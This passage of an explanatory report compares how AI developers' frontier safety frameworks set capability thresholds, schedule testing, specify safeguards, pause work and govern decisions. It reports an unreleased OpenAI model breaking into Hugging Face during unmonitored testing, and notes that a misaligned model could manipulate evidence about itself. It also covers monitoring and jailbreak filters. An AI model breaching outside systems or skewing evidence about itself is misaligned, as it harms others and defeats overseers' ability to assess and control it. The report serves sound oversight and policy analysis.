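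A fixed baseline prevents that kind of drift but becomes less informative over time. Once every public model is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, all of them exceed the threshold, so it no longer separates new models from old ones. Testers also find the comparison harder to recreate each year because they need novices who will work without tools that most people now use every day.

A company could report the risk against both baselines, and Anthropic's current policy comes close to this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk from other developers' systems. If Anthropic uses that comparison to justify proceeding when industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.

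### AI that speeds up AI research

Comparison is hardest in AI research, where the baseline is the speed of research rather than a set of tools. Companies worry about this capability mainly because, if AI greatly accelerated its own development, new dangers could appear faster than anyone could test for them. OpenAI notes that its oversight practices might then no longer be enough to maintain human control.

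A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an AI agent that works as a "superhuman research-scientist". The other is a generational improvement, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

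Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is AI progress at double the usual rate, whether the company observes it or expects it. Until April 2026, the framework described this as "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in a single year. Anthropic (2026) conceded that readers could have taken that wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. The current version compares progress with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

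Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since computing power also limits it.

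Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has the loosest wording of the three. Its threshold concerns AI progress that has accelerated substantially from "historical rates", but the framework doesn't define the historical period. If that period includes recent years, when AI was already helping with the research, the baseline is higher and the threshold is harder to reach.

| Company | Pace that crosses the threshold | Baseline | Evidence that would show it |
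|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 times as fast, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Dates of internal models, and an agreed measure of a "generation" |
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Expected rate and fastest past rate, both without much help from AI | Capability scores over several generations, and an estimate of how much of the gain came from AI, staff and computing power |
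| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster | "Historical rates" | A record of progress, once the company has chosen the years |

A company that made three years of progress in one year because of AI would very likely cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but it would fall short of the pace in OpenAI's. Evidence that a company had crossed OpenAI's threshold would also come late. If each model generation took four weeks and OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the pace would last, about three generations would have passed. This delay is presumably why OpenAI calls the pace the lagging indicator and also has a leading one.

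The leading indicator is much vaguer. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and argues that OpenAI should give a criterion for what would make a research scientist superhuman. It adds that self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked categories for which the GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside evaluator. The criticism is fair, and it is more serious here than it would be in biology, because the evidence about research speed is largely a company's own records, which outsiders cannot replace with a test of their own.

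Anthropic avoids the delay by counting progress it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company determined on that basis that it had met the threshold. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. The rate at which AI would have progressed without help from AI is also harder to check, because nobody can observe it. Even evaluators with extensive inside access may disagree with the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

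### The case for thresholds in words

Companies give reasons for not setting numerical thresholds. Microsoft argued, in a passage METR quoted, that qualitative thresholds give "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing. Anthropic initially specified its tests in advance. It dropped that approach in 2024 because such tests could miss emerging risks or raise an alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

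The AI research threshold supports this argument. Anthropic has tried harder than most firms to define it precisely, giving a multiplier, a baseline and a worked calculation, but still concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its July revision considered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the existing trend might continue. A company setting a fixed number in 2023 would hardly have anticipated this case.

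Flexible definitions leave more to the company's judgement. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier AI research threshold had come to require assessments "that are more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic calls on developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and accepts that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. To address this, it would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

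The companies have a strong case against fixed test scores, which quickly become obsolete, but a much weaker one against stating a risk tolerance. A company could state how many deaths it would risk, and at what probability, and keep that figure even if it changed every test. Even though the science is immature, it could also specify which years "historical rates" covers and give an example of a trial result that it would call meaningful uplift.

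European rules may lead companies to use more precise wording. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to define tiers of risk that "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with the code, and describes its tiers for CBRN weapons as a system that "quantifies model capabilities". However, the second tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for biology almost word for word and contains no numbers other than the year 2021.

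## What makes a new round of testing due

A company can respond to a crossed threshold only if it tests the model in time, so a framework also has to specify when testing is due. The frameworks use four main kinds of evaluation trigger, often in combination. A calendar trigger sets the longest permitted gap between rounds of tests, such as six months. A compute trigger makes tests due once effective compute has grown by a set multiple since the last round. A stage trigger ties tests to an event in a model's life, such as the end of a training run, the first use inside the company or a public release. Under a judgement trigger, the company decides whether a model's capabilities have changed enough to need new tests.

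Effective compute is the hardest of these to measure. Anthropic defined it in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. A model has four times the effective compute of an older model if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining, the long first phase of training, on a weighted mix of data in fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

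### The rule in each framework

The table gives the wording METR quoted in December 2025, except for Anthropic's current policy, which dates from July 2026. Microsoft has revised its framework since then, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

| Company | What makes testing due | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation; a designated officer can also order tests | Compute, calendar, judgement |
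| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed testing trigger; a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" public model or a markedly riskier internal one | Calendar (for reports), stage, judgement |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance has "increased six times" | Calendar, compute |
| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and "at least every six months" | Stage, calendar |
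| OpenAI, version 2 | A new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address | Stage, judgement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | First external deployment, then any version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Stage, judgement |
| Amazon | "On an ongoing basis", including during training, before deployment and before major updates | Stage, judgement |
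| Meta | "A first checkpoint", then further tests if the model performs well enough | Stage, judgement |
| G42 | "Throughout the model lifecycle", with deeper tests if early ones cannot rule out a dangerous capability | Judgement |
| Magic | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench after a training run; also before public deployment of a model that beats the best at coding | Test score, stage |
| xAI, Cohere, Nvidia | No commitment on timing that METR counted | None |

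Some of these rules require less than they appear to. Naver describes quarterly evaluation as its "goal", and only for the risk of losing control of a system. Microsoft's six-month rule applies to a quick screening, which leads to a deeper assessment only if the model shows frontier capabilities. G42 can skip the deeper tests if its model scores lower on public benchmarks than another developer's model that testers have found to be clearly below the threshold, because it then presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This spares a developer behind the frontier some expensive testing, but it assumes that models rank in the same order on public benchmarks as they do on dangerous skills.

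METR found a commitment on evaluation timing in nine of the twelve frameworks, yet Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve at 10% or less for evaluation frequency. The findings probably differ because METR recorded only whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues graded each framework against a standard drawn from other high-risk industries. METR's label for the element, "concrete timelines", was generous, since only Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft named an interval. At least four of the other six mentioned timing without fixing it: Amazon tests "on an ongoing basis", G42 "throughout the model lifecycle" and Google DeepMind "at various moments", while Meta does not specify the timing of its first checkpoint, a saved copy of a model in training. Amazon and Google DeepMind do commit to an assessment before or at a first release.

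### Tenfold growth in eight months

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows tenfold at a steady exponential rate in the eight months after a round of tests. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 10^(*t*/8), so it reaches a multiple *k* after 8 × log₁₀(*k*) months. Fourfold growth takes about 4.8 months (8 × 0.602), and sixfold growth takes about 6.2 months (8 × 0.778).

| Trigger | When testing falls due | Growth in effective compute by then |
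|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Months 3 and 6 | 2.4-fold and 5.6-fold |
| Fourfold growth | Month 4.8 | 4-fold |
| Every six months | Month 6 | 5.6-fold |
| Sixfold growth | Month 6.2 | 6-fold |
| Before a release in month 8 | By month 8 | Up to 10-fold |
| "Periodically" | No date an outsider can name | Unknown |

When a framework combines two triggers, the growth rate determines which comes first. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the fourfold trigger comes before the six-month one if effective compute grows more than about 6.3-fold in eight months, as it does here. Naver's sixfold trigger would hardly ever come first, because each quarterly test restarts the count and growth would have to reach sixfold within three months, a pace of about 119-fold in eight months.

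Testing also takes time. Anthropic wanted, "ideally", to finish its tests and decide on the results "within about a month" of the trigger. In the example, that would be month 5.8, when effective compute would have grown 5.3-fold. A company that wants no more than fourfold growth between completed rounds therefore has to start testing earlier.

Progress is rarely this steady. If a developer made all its gains in one large six-week training run, a compute trigger would require testing during the run, while a three-month schedule would leave the new model untested for another six weeks. But a compute trigger can also fail to cover a release. In the steady case, a model released in month 4 would have only 3.2 times the effective compute of the last one tested, so version 2.2 would not automatically require a comprehensive assessment. The deployments covered by OpenAI's rule include every frontier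 model the company plans to release externally.

The triggers also differ in what information outsiders need to check them. A release date is public, so anyone can see whether a company published its test results by then, though not always when it ran the tests. Outsiders can check a calendar trigger if the company publishes the date of each round. Checking a compute trigger requires the developer's internal measurements, although outsiders could make a rough estimate if companies disclosed the computation used in large training runs, as Belfield proposes. No outsider can show that a company has broken a promise to test "periodically" unless the company stops testing altogether.

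### How hard the testers must try

Even a timely test is of little use if elicitation is weak, and METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks. The main elicitation techniques are better prompts, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps).

One of the most demanding rules, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, required the company to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. The company had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or bypass the safeguards, so it had to test versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little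 as possible. It would also make an informal forecast of how far results might improve before the next round of testing.

The main rules for risk reports in version 3.4 don't include that list. Under those rules, Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The company's reasons for not fixing its tests in advance hardly justify dropping a minimum level of effort, because testers can commit to removing a model's refusals without first deciding what to ask it.

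OpenAI's commitment is also specific. It tests with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. It adds fine-tuning when outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model too, such as when it releases the weights. Microsoft promises fine-tuning or improved prompts and scaffolding, and matches its resources to those of the attackers it has in mind. G42 may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. Google DeepMind only "seek[s] to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding". Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" but names no techniques in the passage METR quoted.

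Better elicitation can make an old test result misleading even if the model has not changed. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. That possibility is the best argument for retesting at fixed intervals. Under its six-month rule, Anthropic measured accumulated improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Microsoft similarly said its six-month screening was meant to assess progress in fine-tuning and tools.

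The other large developers mostly retest when they change a model themselves. OpenAI's rule applies again if a deployment enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that make its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable", or if a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Amazon retests before a major update that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities, and Google DeepMind reassesses new versions that have become materially better. These rules are sensible for a company's own changes. But if outsiders discover a much better way to use a model that has been on sale for a year, only a fixed schedule or an alert member of staff would prompt another test.

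### Testing before anyone outside can use the model

A trigger tied to public release comes too late for harm that happens earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring a model at work is different from testing its capabilities, but judgement triggers have the same weakness, because the company decides whether to test partly based on what it expects the tests to find.

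OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for all models at least as capable as the model Sol. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimated that this takes roughly 20% more computation. Monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour between rounds of tests, but it cannot show what a model could do if someone deliberately tried to misuse it.

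The frameworks differ on internal use. OpenAI's covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. The company may also select a checkpoint for testing during development if it forecasts a severe risk. Google DeepMind assesses some aspects of risk throughout development, but only the first external deployment automatically requires a risk assessment. Amazon promises tests during training, which would normally precede internal use, but does not say when in training they will happen.

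Anthropic's current policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed publicly. Because the deadline runs from that determination rather than from the first day of use, outsiders may learn of the risk well after employees start using the model, even if Anthropic meets the deadline. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes a section to the company's separate review process before internal deployment.

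Legal rules add some deadlines, though more for reports than for tests. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at suitable points, which they may define by time, computation or stage of development. They must also update their reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months. These rules, which METR quoted alongside the frameworks, give outsiders who can see the reports a firmer timetable than most companies had set for themselves.

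### Do fixed dates rush the tests?

The main objection to a fixed interval is that it may force testers to finish before they have elicited everything a model can do. Anthropic ran into this problem under the first version of its policy, which set a three-month interval. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The new version also clarified how to count the interval, which had been ambiguous.

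Anthropic had other evidence that its tests needed more work. Some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. In one field, the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish the old policy's required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities.

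A three-day overrun is weak evidence for doubling the interval, although the objection is reasonable. Anthropic could have begun testing earlier, or kept the three-month interval and allowed itself two weeks' grace. In the example above, moving from a three-month interval to a six-month one raises the growth between tests from 2.4-fold to 5.6-fold. The fourfold compute trigger in version 2.2 would have limited that growth by making tests due in month 4.8, but outsiders could not see the measurement it depended on.

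Letting a company's judgement trigger testing avoids the rush. OpenAI ran its additional evaluations of Astra because of early evidence, at a time when no fixed schedule would have required them. But this works only if the company notices such evidence and acts on it, so a fixed date is most useful when the company has noticed nothing.

A fixed date also makes delay visible. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because it had set a deadline. A company that tests "on an ongoing basis" could wait another three months and have no missed deadline to report.

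## What a company must do once a threshold is reached

Under most frameworks, once a model reaches a threshold for a dangerous capability, the company's safeguards must meet a certain standard before development or release can continue. This requires little of the company if the standard is vague. For example, in a passage quoted by METR, Amazon promised that once tests showed a model had crossed a threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", a commitment that almost any safeguard would satisfy.

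Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI sort safeguards into containment measures against theft, deployment measures against misuse, and assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model will not cause severe harm of its own accord. They scored the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic adopted its current policy.

### From test result to decision

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it could help novices make a known biological weapon. When automated tests suggest that a new model has reached this threshold, staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. If it has, OpenAI needs security controls that meet its "High standard" and, before any external release, safeguards against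 misuse that meet the same standard. A Safeguards Report then describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group recommends release, further evaluation or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

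The High standard is less definite than the procedure. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets a threshold for how well each one must work only when it plans a particular deployment. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance OpenAI needs, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism of the standard is fair, but the procedure does at least oblige OpenAI to record the group's decision and reasoning.

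Google DeepMind takes its security standards from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's five security levels rank defences by the attackers they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. The company matches these levels to its Critical Capability Levels and gives a reason for each match. At one level, it argues that a thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones and that "substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended", which leaves the company free to do less. For misuse, it lists measures that its response "may include", then evaluates their effectiveness and limitations internally. Stelling and colleagues found no executive risk officer in its framework.

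G42 ties its safeguards to four levels of capability, so a model's test results determine which safeguards it needs. One of its security standards requires that theft of the weights be "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups, terrorist organisations or organised crime. This earned G42 90% for describing how secure a model must be, the highest score of the twelve. The framework mentions a role close to that of a chief risk officer but does not describe it in detail.

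Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections. These include filters for dangerous requests and answers that are at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the board.

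For automated AI research, the gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is wider. It recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for any developer that reaches this threshold, but for itself it promises "moonshot" research projects on security, comprehensive logs of critical development work, and regular tests of its models' behaviour. It also planned to become better than all the participants in its reward programme combined at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal for its chemical and biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

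These rules tend to be missing or incomplete at the highest levels of capability. OpenAI's framework sets no standard for its Critical level, G42 did not define deployment measures for its fourth level, and Anthropic's 2025 policy left the safeguards for its next safety level largely undefined. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Although companies can hardly choose the right filter for a model that does not exist yet, they can say in advance which attackers the filter must stop, as G42 and Google DeepMind did for security.

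### Stronger promises on theft than on misuse

The scores from Stelling and colleagues show how unevenly the twelve companies describe their safeguards.

| Purpose of the safeguards | Scores for the measures | Highest | How companies define success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing theft of the weights | 0% to 74% | Amazon | Google DeepMind scored 50% for a measurable standard; only one other company scored above zero |
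| Blocking misuse | 10% to 40% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | No company scored above 10% for a measurable standard |
| Preventing loss of control | 0% to 30%, with a median of 6% | OpenAI | Eight companies scored 0% for any standard |

Amazon described its security infrastructure in nearly three pages. It said that it encrypts data with AES-256 GCM and that its key management service has level 3 certification under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored zero. METR counted both among the eleven companies committed to securing model weights.

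Amazon's details are easier to verify than a general assurance, but they don't specify how much protection the controls must provide. Strong encryption, for example, does not stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the weights. A RAND level specifies the required protection but not how to achieve it. A good framework would contain both, and an outside auditor would test whether the controls achieve the level. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive outside checks of this kind, and each scored just 25% for them.

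Commitments against misuse vary less but are vaguer. OpenAI best described what its safeguards should achieve. It can argue that a model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch malicious users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company set a measurable standard such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's rule that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries looks like an exception, though they may have read it as a measure of the model's risk.

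A percentage standard would need to specify whether it counts attempts or attackers. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The same filter would therefore look much better if a company counted attempts than if it counted determined attackers. Anthropic's present standard avoids this problem by comparing new filters with its original ones, but outsiders would need the results for both to check whether the standard is met.

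#### Models that act on their own

Companies know least about preventing loss of control, as their frameworks show. OpenAI, which scored highest, lists five claims it might make about a model: that it cannot cause the harm autonomously, that it reliably applies human values, that it follows instructions ruling the harm out, that human and AI overseers can stop it, or that the surrounding system leaves it without the means to cause the harm. Stelling and colleagues regard these as behavioural goals because OpenAI does not say what evidence would establish them. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest level of misalignment capability.

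The low scores partly reflect immature science, and a company that invented a precise standard today might only create false confidence. A misaligned model could also manipulate the evidence about itself, a problem security engineers rarely face. Anthropic warns of this because AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and it therefore recommends very high standards of evidence for such models.

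OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a stricter procedure in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

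### When work has to stop

The if-then rule also has to cover cases where the safeguards are not good enough. The table compares the main halt clauses. The entries for OpenAI, Meta and xAI come from the versions of their frameworks METR surveyed in 2025.

| Company | Condition | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical threshold and OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level | To "halt further development" |
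| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "We will stop development" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Other cases | It "would strongly consider pausing" |
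| xAI | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

A company that says it "will" act is bound to do so once the condition is met, but xAI says only that it "may" act, which does not bind it. Stelling and colleagues still gave xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic the same score for their halt policies, 50%, and no other company scored above 25%. Their study assesses whether commitments are present, not how good they are, so companies with the same score may have made promises of different strength. Stelling and colleagues also observe that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development.

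A company would keep its discretion even if every "may" in its framework were replaced with "will". Meta decides whether it can mitigate a risk. OpenAI would halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. Read literally, the clause would let development resume once the standard was written, although a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI also does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

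The Astra case shows how a halt clause can lead to a partial stop. When OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. It also restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and had monitors read its reasoning during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

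OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including training related to Astra, after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by then.

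Anthropic's new promises to delay are narrower than the commitment they replaced. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The new promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

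This definition caused an ambiguity in November, when Anthropic declared the threshold met because of the progress it expected. Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic can therefore treat the threshold as met without classifying its newest released model as highly capable. It is unclear whether duties that depend on a highly capable model apply in the meantime.

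### Rivals as a reason to relax

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all let other developers' conduct affect their own obligations. OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. OpenAI may lower its requirements in a field if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

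Under the same framework, whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to acknowledge this comparison publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking its competitor clause.

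Google DeepMind added its clause to its framework later, and that clause is broader, covering all its protocols. Meta has no need to relax a safeguard, because its threshold already includes a comparison with rivals in the word "uniquely".

Anthropic's version 3.4, by contrast, specifies when competitors' conduct would make its requirements stricter. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard and Anthropic could bear the same burden, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

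None of these promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, even though the pressure to cut corners would be greatest then. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

#### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic defends such clauses by arguing that risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest for misuse, since criminals can turn to a rival's unprotected model.

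The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival is less careful works less well for loss of control, because each company's accident risk adds to the total. Suppose two careful developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident and a careless one has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 7%. If the careful developers relax until their own risk is 4%, each is still safer than the careless one, but the total rises to about 12%. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival would permit this. Its condition about overall risk should forbid it, so most of the protection depends on how honestly and accurately OpenAI judges that risk.

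Stelling and colleagues warn of a collective weakening, which can affect safeguards as well as thresholds because each relaxation lowers the baseline for the next company. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such relaxation publicly, which would at least make it visible. A rule that restored the old safeguards once the rival improved would limit the damage.

It is also uncertain how far a company falls behind by stopping. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August 2026 and still released it less than four weeks later as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. A delay of a few weeks is little evidence of what a year's delay would do, but it is a reason to doubt that every pause is self-defeating.

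### Who can overrule the decision

Many of these rules depend on judgement, so it matters who makes the decisions and who can reverse them. At OpenAI, the final decision-makers can overrule their own safety advisers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, but also interprets the policy and oversees its implementation. To limit this concentration of power, Anthropic lets staff report noncompliance to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and reports about the officer can go to a board member. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

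Few companies had anything similar in 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% each for mentioning a related role. The other eight documented no such role. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other high-risk industries help to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. A company that copied the best governance practice from each of its peers would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest such gap in the study. Appointing a risk officer or commissioning an audit requires no new research, so immature science is a poor excuse for not doing so.

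Outside checks were mostly optional. Only OpenAI and G42 described external verification of their misuse safeguards, and both scored 25% because they left it to their own discretion. OpenAI will have third parties test those safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants it and "if high quality third-party testing is available". Anthropic now promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

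All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Without such a promise, a company could commission several evaluations and let only the favourable ones be published. Anthropic's current policy goes further than any framework in that study. External reviewers of its Risk Reports must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review at any time. Unless it does, a review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions that would prevent readers from properly judging its conclusions.

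When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR then published its doubts about whether the July models were still below the early warning threshold.

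## How independent scorecards graded the frameworks

METR could publish informed doubts about Anthropic's models because Anthropic had given it inside access. Most outside graders can use only what companies publish or choose to tell them. Several have graded companies this way, and they disagree about some of the best-known companies.

### SaferAI's 780 judgements

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced the most detailed scorecard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and traces the ways they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers its risk tolerance and thresholds.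 Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it monitors them, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Criteria also have weights within each dimension. For example, having a risk committee at management level counts for a quarter of "decision-making", which counts for a quarter of governance. Governance is a quarter of the total, so the committee criterion contributes about 1.6% of it (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

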